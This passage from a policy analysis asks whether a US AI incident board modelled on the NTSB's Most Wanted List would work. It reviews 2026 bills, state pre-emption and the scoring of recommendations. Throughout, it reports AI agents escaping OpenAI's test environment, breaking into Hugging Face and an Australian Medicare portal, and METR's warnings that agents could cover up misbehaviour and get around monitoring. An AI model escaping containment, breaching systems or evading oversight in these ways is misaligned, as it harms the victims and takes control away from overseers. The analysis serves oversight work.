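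The Salt Typhoon review ended before it was finished, and the body most likely to follow up on the earlier recommendations was gone. A department could end the board's work because the board existed under an executive order. The NTSB exists by statute, so only Congress can abolish it.

### The bills of 2026

On 24 September Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations that would resemble the NTSB in several ways. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. The board would have subpoena power but no regulatory power, and would have to publish its findings and recommendations. It would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and examine near misses and failures of government oversight. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill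 Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* also describes a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses.

Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The board could not regulate or assign liability, and a majority of its members would have to approve each investigation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reported that the board would also have to publish its criteria for choosing incidents. GAO pressed the NTSB for something similar when it audited the Most Wanted List.

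| Proposal | Who would appoint it | Power to compel evidence | Recipients of recommendations | Duty to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Algorithms Safety Board (from 2016) | Left open, with industry as one possible founder | Left open | The public and industry | None proposed |
| Incident regime (2025) | The government, which would use one of its agencies | Yes | AI developers | Developers must make the changes |
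| Markey's bill (2026) | President, with Senate confirmation | Yes, by subpoena | Companies and government, in public reports | None in published summaries |
| ROOT CAUSE Act (2026) | Under membership rules in the bill | Bill sets rules on access to information | Not named in published summaries | None in published summaries |

Markey's board would be better placed to investigate a failure by CISA, since a board inside CISA would depend on the agency for its staff and budget. Either would be harder to dissolve than the Cyber Safety Review Board because a law would establish it. Both would focus mainly on cyber incidents, so they would probably not investigate a biased hiring system or a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice, both of which Shneiderman's board would have covered.

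Neither bill's published summary includes a requirement like the Transportation Department's duty to reply to NTSB recommendations within 90 days, so a developer could ignore a recommendation without giving a reason. The omission is curious because requiring a reply is much less intrusive than a subpoena and leaves the developer free to reject the recommendation.

Other bills would supply parts of an investigation system without a board:

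- Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Five federal officials would choose government members, and the outside experts would include some from AI companies. Its duties are to develop technical evaluations and best practices, and companies would report incidents voluntarily to a separate database.
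- The AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, would also make them report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).
- The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department. The department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

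The second and third of these would help a board whatever its powers, since it can't investigate incidents it never hears about. The NTSB rarely has this problem because plane crashes are hard to hide.

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and any that fail to pass before the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but it was still unclear what their work on AI would look like (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. On 19 November, a bipartisan group in the House released an outline for broader AI safety legislation (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

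### Who could act on a recommendation

An American AI safety board would have no regulator like the FAA to send its recommendations to. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to advanced models, and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Two bills would change this. The Frontier Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Most recommendations, such as one to keep activity logs for longer, would address risks far below that threshold, so the assessors might be more useful to a board than the power to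 suspend.

The American AI Security Act would make National Security Agency (NSA) recommendations close to binding. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would have to submit a covered model for review before release, and could generally release it only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. The developer could go ahead if the government missed its 30-day deadline, which could be extended by another 30 days. An investigation of a serious incident could easily take longer than that, but the NSA could apply a board's findings when it reviewed the next model.

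Several existing authorities could receive recommendations now:

- **European Commission.** It could receive one, though it would owe an American board no reply. It could enforce the substance only where this matched a duty in the AI Act, under which it can demand information from providers of general-purpose models and fine them.
- **California.** The state could receive one. Its Attorney General could enforce it only where it matched a duty in state law, such as the requirement for large developers to report critical safety incidents.
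- **Illinois.** The legislature could receive a request to change the law. State officials could not enforce a federal board's recommendation as such.
- **New York.** The state could receive one, and could enforce it only where it matched the RAISE Act, its law on advanced AI models, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 creates no enforcement power. The companies could choose to treat a board's recommendations as part of their commitments, but the administration calls the accord only "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal told the September hearing that companies could decide to stop being morally bound.

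## How each part of the list would work for AI

The Most Wanted List relied on conditions that the NTSB did not create. The NTSB had good accident records, at least for aviation. The DOT agencies had a legal duty to reply to it, and the states were free to pass the laws it wanted. An AI safety board would start without most of these conditions, but it would have far fewer organisations to persuade.

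### Scoring three recommendations from 2026

An AI board could apply the NTSB's 2019 scoring formula to the recommendations that followed the AI incidents of 2026. Three of them are:

- METR, the nonprofit that examined the Hugging Face breach, wants AI companies to log incidents in which agents act against people's intentions. Independent researchers would lead or review the investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.
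- Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, ask policymakers to support persistent, verifiable identifiers for AI agents that interact with critical infrastructure.
- A committee of Australia's parliament proposed that developers track incidents and report them to the government by clear deadlines, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which relies on ABC News.

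Nobody has published ratings of these recommendations, so the scores below are only illustrative. The points in brackets are each score multiplied by its weight.

| Criterion | Weight | Independent investigations | Agent identifiers | Reporting deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential risk | 4 | 4 (16 points) | 3 (12 points) | 3 (12 points) |
| Likelihood of success | 2 | 2 (4 points) | 2 (4 points) | 4 (8 points) |
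| External support | 2 | 3 (6 points) | 2 (4 points) | 5 (10 points) |
| Number of open recommendations | 1 | 1 (1 point) | 1 (1 point) | 1 (1 point) |
| Total | | 27 | 21 | 31 |
| Reaches 30? | | No | No | Yes |

Independent investigations score highest for potential risk because finding out why agents misbehave could prevent many later incidents. The other two measures would help authorities trace or notice an incident but would not remove its cause. No measure gets a 5, because the incidents so far have done no significant damage, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. 80,000 Hours considers losing control of AI the world's most pressing problem, so it is unlikely to be playing down the harm. Each measure gets 1 for open recommendations because no AI board has issued any.

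Reporting deadlines do well on the remaining criteria. The Australian committee's Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair both signed the proposal, and the government already hoped to pass a law on advanced AI models in early 2027. OpenAI told the committee that it would welcome mandatory reporting, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. METR's proposal is much more demanding for companies, since outside researchers would run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for the origins of the behaviour. Identifiers would require many developers and infrastructure operators to agree on a standard, which is hard to do in two years.

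Independent investigations would rank first on potential risk alone, but the formula ranks reporting deadlines first, and only they reach the 30 points needed to pass. This result depends on two guesses about politics, the scores for likelihood of success and external support. If staff scored reporting one point lower on both, it would tie with investigations at 27 and nothing would pass. If they instead scored investigations one point higher on both, the two would tie at 31.

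Under the formula, the board would also campaign for the measure that least needs a campaign, since the Australian government was planning to legislate anyway. The NTSB's 2021 criteria would suit an AI board better. The agency considered whether recipients had done too little and whether its advocacy could make a difference, and independent investigations would do well on both criteria.

The potential risk scores are the hardest to improve. METR documented 44 incidents in a May 2026 report, using models and information that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to share. Nobody knows how many incidents those companies or their competitors missed. A board would need compulsory incident reports to count events as the NTSB's aviation office does, and a common scale to rate their severity. The Institute for Security and Technology already has one scale, for loss of control, and its *What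 We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts three of the year's incidents at Level 2.

### Naming a handful of companies

Most of the bodies that received NTSB recommendations were unfamiliar to the public. An AI board would send its recommendations mainly to a few large, well-known developers. It could publish a single page showing how each company had responded to each recommendation, and no company could go unnoticed the way one of 50 states or hundreds of trucking firms could. Customers, investors and the companies' own staff might read it.

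The weeks after the Hugging Face breach give some support to this argument. Fortune (2026) reported that three days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role, AI executives were publicly demanding more detail, and the company said it would publish a technical report "for everyone". By 29 July OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its first account. *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, published by Platformer, reports that the company then announced changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring. Two other AI companies disclosed incidents of their own.

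OpenAI faced more than public pressure, however. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more information, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reported. OpenAI had also just caused an attack that was in the news. A board's list would mostly name companies that had declined a recommendation when no such incident was in the news, and publicity is likely to have less effect then. None of the ten recipients GAO interviewed said that the NTSB's list had prompted them to act.

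Competition is another problem, because a developer that adopts a costly safeguard alone may fall behind its rivals. An FAA rule binds every airline at once, so no airline loses business by complying. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 dedicated GPUs, the chips that run AI models, to review its records for past incidents. A rival that skipped such a review could use that many chips to train its next model.

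Naming companies might also discourage them from admitting problems, since a board's list could hurt those that do. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the Australian inquiry that his company's breach of a Medicare statistics portal might never have come to light if OpenAI had not emailed the agency.

The board could reduce both problems by addressing each recommendation to all the large developers and publishing every reply. Another way to avoid penalising one company is a common safety pact, which state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois asked the industry to agree on in September, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Naming companies would probably work best for measures that are easy to adopt and embarrassing to refuse, such as telling victims promptly. It would do much less to persuade a company to delay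 a model.

The number of recipients may not stay small either. Covino and colleagues expect attacks to become harder to detect and attribute as more capable open-weight models spread. Anyone can download and run these models, and a board has no way to shame thousands of users it can't identify.

### Who would have to answer

Nobody would have to reply to an AI board unless Congress passed a law requiring it. The Transportation Department had to report on the NTSB's list because a statute required it, and the department was responsible for most of the subjects on the list. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, say that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Covino and colleagues think the breach probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the California, Illinois and New York laws. They say companies have to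 provide little more than a summary even when an incident meets those thresholds.

Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack, to be answered by 1 October, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. His letter, like the attorneys general's, sought facts about one company's conduct. Neither letter creates a continuing duty to say whether the company will adopt a recommendation, or to explain a year later why it has not.

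Congress could give that duty to the Commerce Department. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation oversee the largest developers, with $300 million over three years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already work with the centre voluntarily, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). But if the department could not order developers to act, its report to Congress would mostly repeat what the developers had told it.

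A better design would require the developers themselves to reply to the board's recommendations. Congress never required this of airlines or railroads, and it would be simpler for AI because there are few large developers. Each would state publicly which recommendations it accepted, when it would carry them out, and why it refused the rest. The Transportation Department's experience suggests that this alone would not speed up many measures, but a board could at least check the stated reasons and challenge them.

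The government also needs a named office to receive reports, as the Medicare case showed. An OpenAI agent entered the portal on 19 June, and the company's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that takes tips from the public. Staff found the message in a routine check the next day, but the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of it for nine days, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

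### State campaigns and federal pre-emption

State AI lawmaking resembles the NTSB's campaigns in some ways. States are acting while Congress debates, and Congress often later borrows from what states have built, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Some bills need the kind of help that NTSB witnesses gave to seat-belt bills. Utah representative Doug Fiefia, for example, withdrew a bill in 2026 that would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, and he plans to reintroduce it, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

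A seat-belt law protects only people travelling in the state that passes it, so the NTSB had to persuade states one at a time. But a state law on how a company tests its AI models could change its testing everywhere, since the company is unlikely to build a separate model for each state, so an AI board might need to persuade only California or New York.

That reach also gives industry a reason to resist. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argues that inconsistent state rules are costly, especially for smaller businesses. In May 2026, the trade group asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

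At the start of December 2026, no federal statute had overridden, or pre-empted, the states' AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. By March 2026 supporters had failed twice to attach pre-emption to unrelated legislation, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. The other steps came from the executive branch and from a regulator:

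- An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- A White House framework of March 2026 asked Congress to override state laws. It said that states should not be allowed to regulate AI development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).
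- In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal regulation and are therefore pre-empted.

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, contends that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law. Federal pressure may still have had some effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the suits against it by xAI and the Justice Department.

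The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would affect an AI board most directly. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Two of the three recommendations scored above are about investigating or reporting incidents, so a board would find it hard to pursue them through state legislatures. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision under which more protective state laws would survive, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month.

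If the original clause became law, a board could still campaign in the states on subjects such as fraud and child protection. The White House framework would leave general laws on these subjects in place, but it is unclear which other state laws would remain. For example, Texas prohibits developing AI that encourages people to commit suicide, and AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) quotes a law professor who said a federal law could override parts of the Texas code.

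Congress paid states to pass the seat-belt and booster-seat laws that the NTSB wanted, but the December 2025 order threatens the federal funding of states that regulate AI.

### Whether AI incidents move Congress

Eight days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, advocates sent Congress an open letter (Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter 7.29.26* (2026)), and a Senate hearing and several bills followed. Lau and colleagues reported that more than half of voters in NBC's November exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. That question combined AI with data centres, which many voters may dislike for raising electricity prices, so it does not measure concern about agents that break into other companies' systems.

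Arnold and Llerena, who want a federal investigative body, conceded that the breach was "not as severe as a plane crash". Nobody died, and the victims were organisations. After the 2025 collision near Washington, the victims' families kept pressing Congress for a law after one bill failed. Nobody has the same personal reason to lobby for Hugging Face. This does not prove that Congress will lose interest, since even the collision had not produced a law on cockpit displays nearly two years later.

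Harm to children from chatbots could hold attention longer. AP described it as a widespread, bipartisan concern, and parents who blame a chatbot for an injury or a death could press for AI safety as bereaved families did for aviation safety. An AI board could help them only if it could investigate such cases, but the boards that Congress considered in 2026 would concentrate on cyber incidents.

Warnings seem to have had little effect when no one had been harmed, as with the near collisions on runways. METR's 44 incidents were public two months before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The Senate hearing came only after the agents had attacked another company.

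Lawmakers also find it easier to require a measure if somebody can show what it would have done. OpenAI's technical report describes a test roughly like the NTSB's simulation of cockpit alerts. The company ran its automated review system on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. But OpenAI was testing its own safeguard, and a flag helps only if someone responds to it. An independent board would need the records and the models to repeat the test.

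Explaining why the agents acted as they did is harder still. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues for a field of "model forensics", because a harmful act alone does not show why the model did it. Researchers who have looked further into worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. An NTSB investigator can draw on decades of work on metal fatigue and fuel vapour, while an AI board would have to develop some of its methods during its first investigations. If it announced a cause too early, it could persuade Congress to require the wrong remedy.

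### Recommendations that outlast a model

The NTSB generally allowed three to five years for action, which would be a long time in AI, where developers replace their most advanced models within months. METR reviewed a risk report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that September. Fiefia, objecting to a proposed three-year limit on state laws, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

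Suppose a board took six months to investigate an incident and then, like the NTSB, spent nearly a year preparing a list that ran for two years. An item would appear about 18 months after the incident and stay on the list until three and a half years after it. By then the company would probably have retired the model and the test environment involved. Even with a yearly list, the item would stay on until about two and a half years after the incident.

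Some recommendations would become obsolete much sooner. The agents escaped OpenAI's test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, and a recommendation to repair that flaw would be carried out before a board could vote on a list.

Other recommendations concern how a company works, so they would be just as relevant to its next model. They could include monitoring agents closely enough to notice an escape within hours, keeping complete transcripts, and giving investigators access to staff, models and training data. OpenAI did not find evidence of the escape until nine or ten days after it began, according to Covino and colleagues. If companies were slow to adopt these measures, each new incident might leave too little evidence to explain it.

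Even these lasting requests would need revision. In October, METR warned that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour and said companies should protect the tools that record what agents do as security-critical. The same month, it announced that two researchers had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. A recommendation that specified one logging tool would become outdated, while one that only asked for "better monitoring" would be as hard to close as the NTSB's broad headings after 2011. The board could instead define a testable result, for example that an agent cannot alter its own log and that investigators can obtain the log within a week.

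Fast change in AI would also help a board in one respect, because companies can act without a rulemaking. Most of the first successes on the NTSB's 2019–2020 list came from requests to companies or trade associations. OpenAI announced its changes within weeks of disclosing the breach. A board could reasonably expect a developer to act in three to six months, and could revise its open recommendations as models changed. It could also issue early findings. METR says a full investigation may take weeks or months, but a narrower first one could establish the basic facts sooner.

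### The choice between a list and no list

The best argument for a list is that AI recommendations come from many places and nobody ranks them. METR wants independent investigations, Covino and colleagues make ten proposals, an Australian committee wants deadlines, and state lawmakers want a pact. A legislator with little time cannot tell which matters most. A board could choose the most important ones in a single vote, and a campaigner could then cite that vote in a state capitol, as an advocacy group did with the NTSB's listing of ignition locks. Reviewing the list on a regular date might also hurry some recipients, as the NTSB's 2005 review may have hurried the FAA's fuel-tank proposal. The list would be most valuable for dangers that have not yet caused a memorable incident.

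The NTSB no longer keeps a list, a change that Chair Jennifer Homendy said would let the agency respond more quickly to emerging issues. Her reason is stronger for AI, where an urgent issue can appear and change in the time it takes to prepare one list. An AI board would also begin with very few recommendations, so the NTSB's original reason for making a list would not yet apply. A board with 30 open recommendations could publish all of them, with each company's reply and the date of its last action, and update the page the same day anything changed. Staff who would have spent months choosing items for a list could instead check whether companies had done what they promised.

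A list would not fix the board's main weaknesses either, because it can't compel evidence or oblige a developer to reply. AI also does not lack publicity now. A new board would therefore do better to start with a complete public register. Ranking its recommendations would make more sense once there were too many for a legislator or reporter to follow, or once AI incidents no longer made the news.
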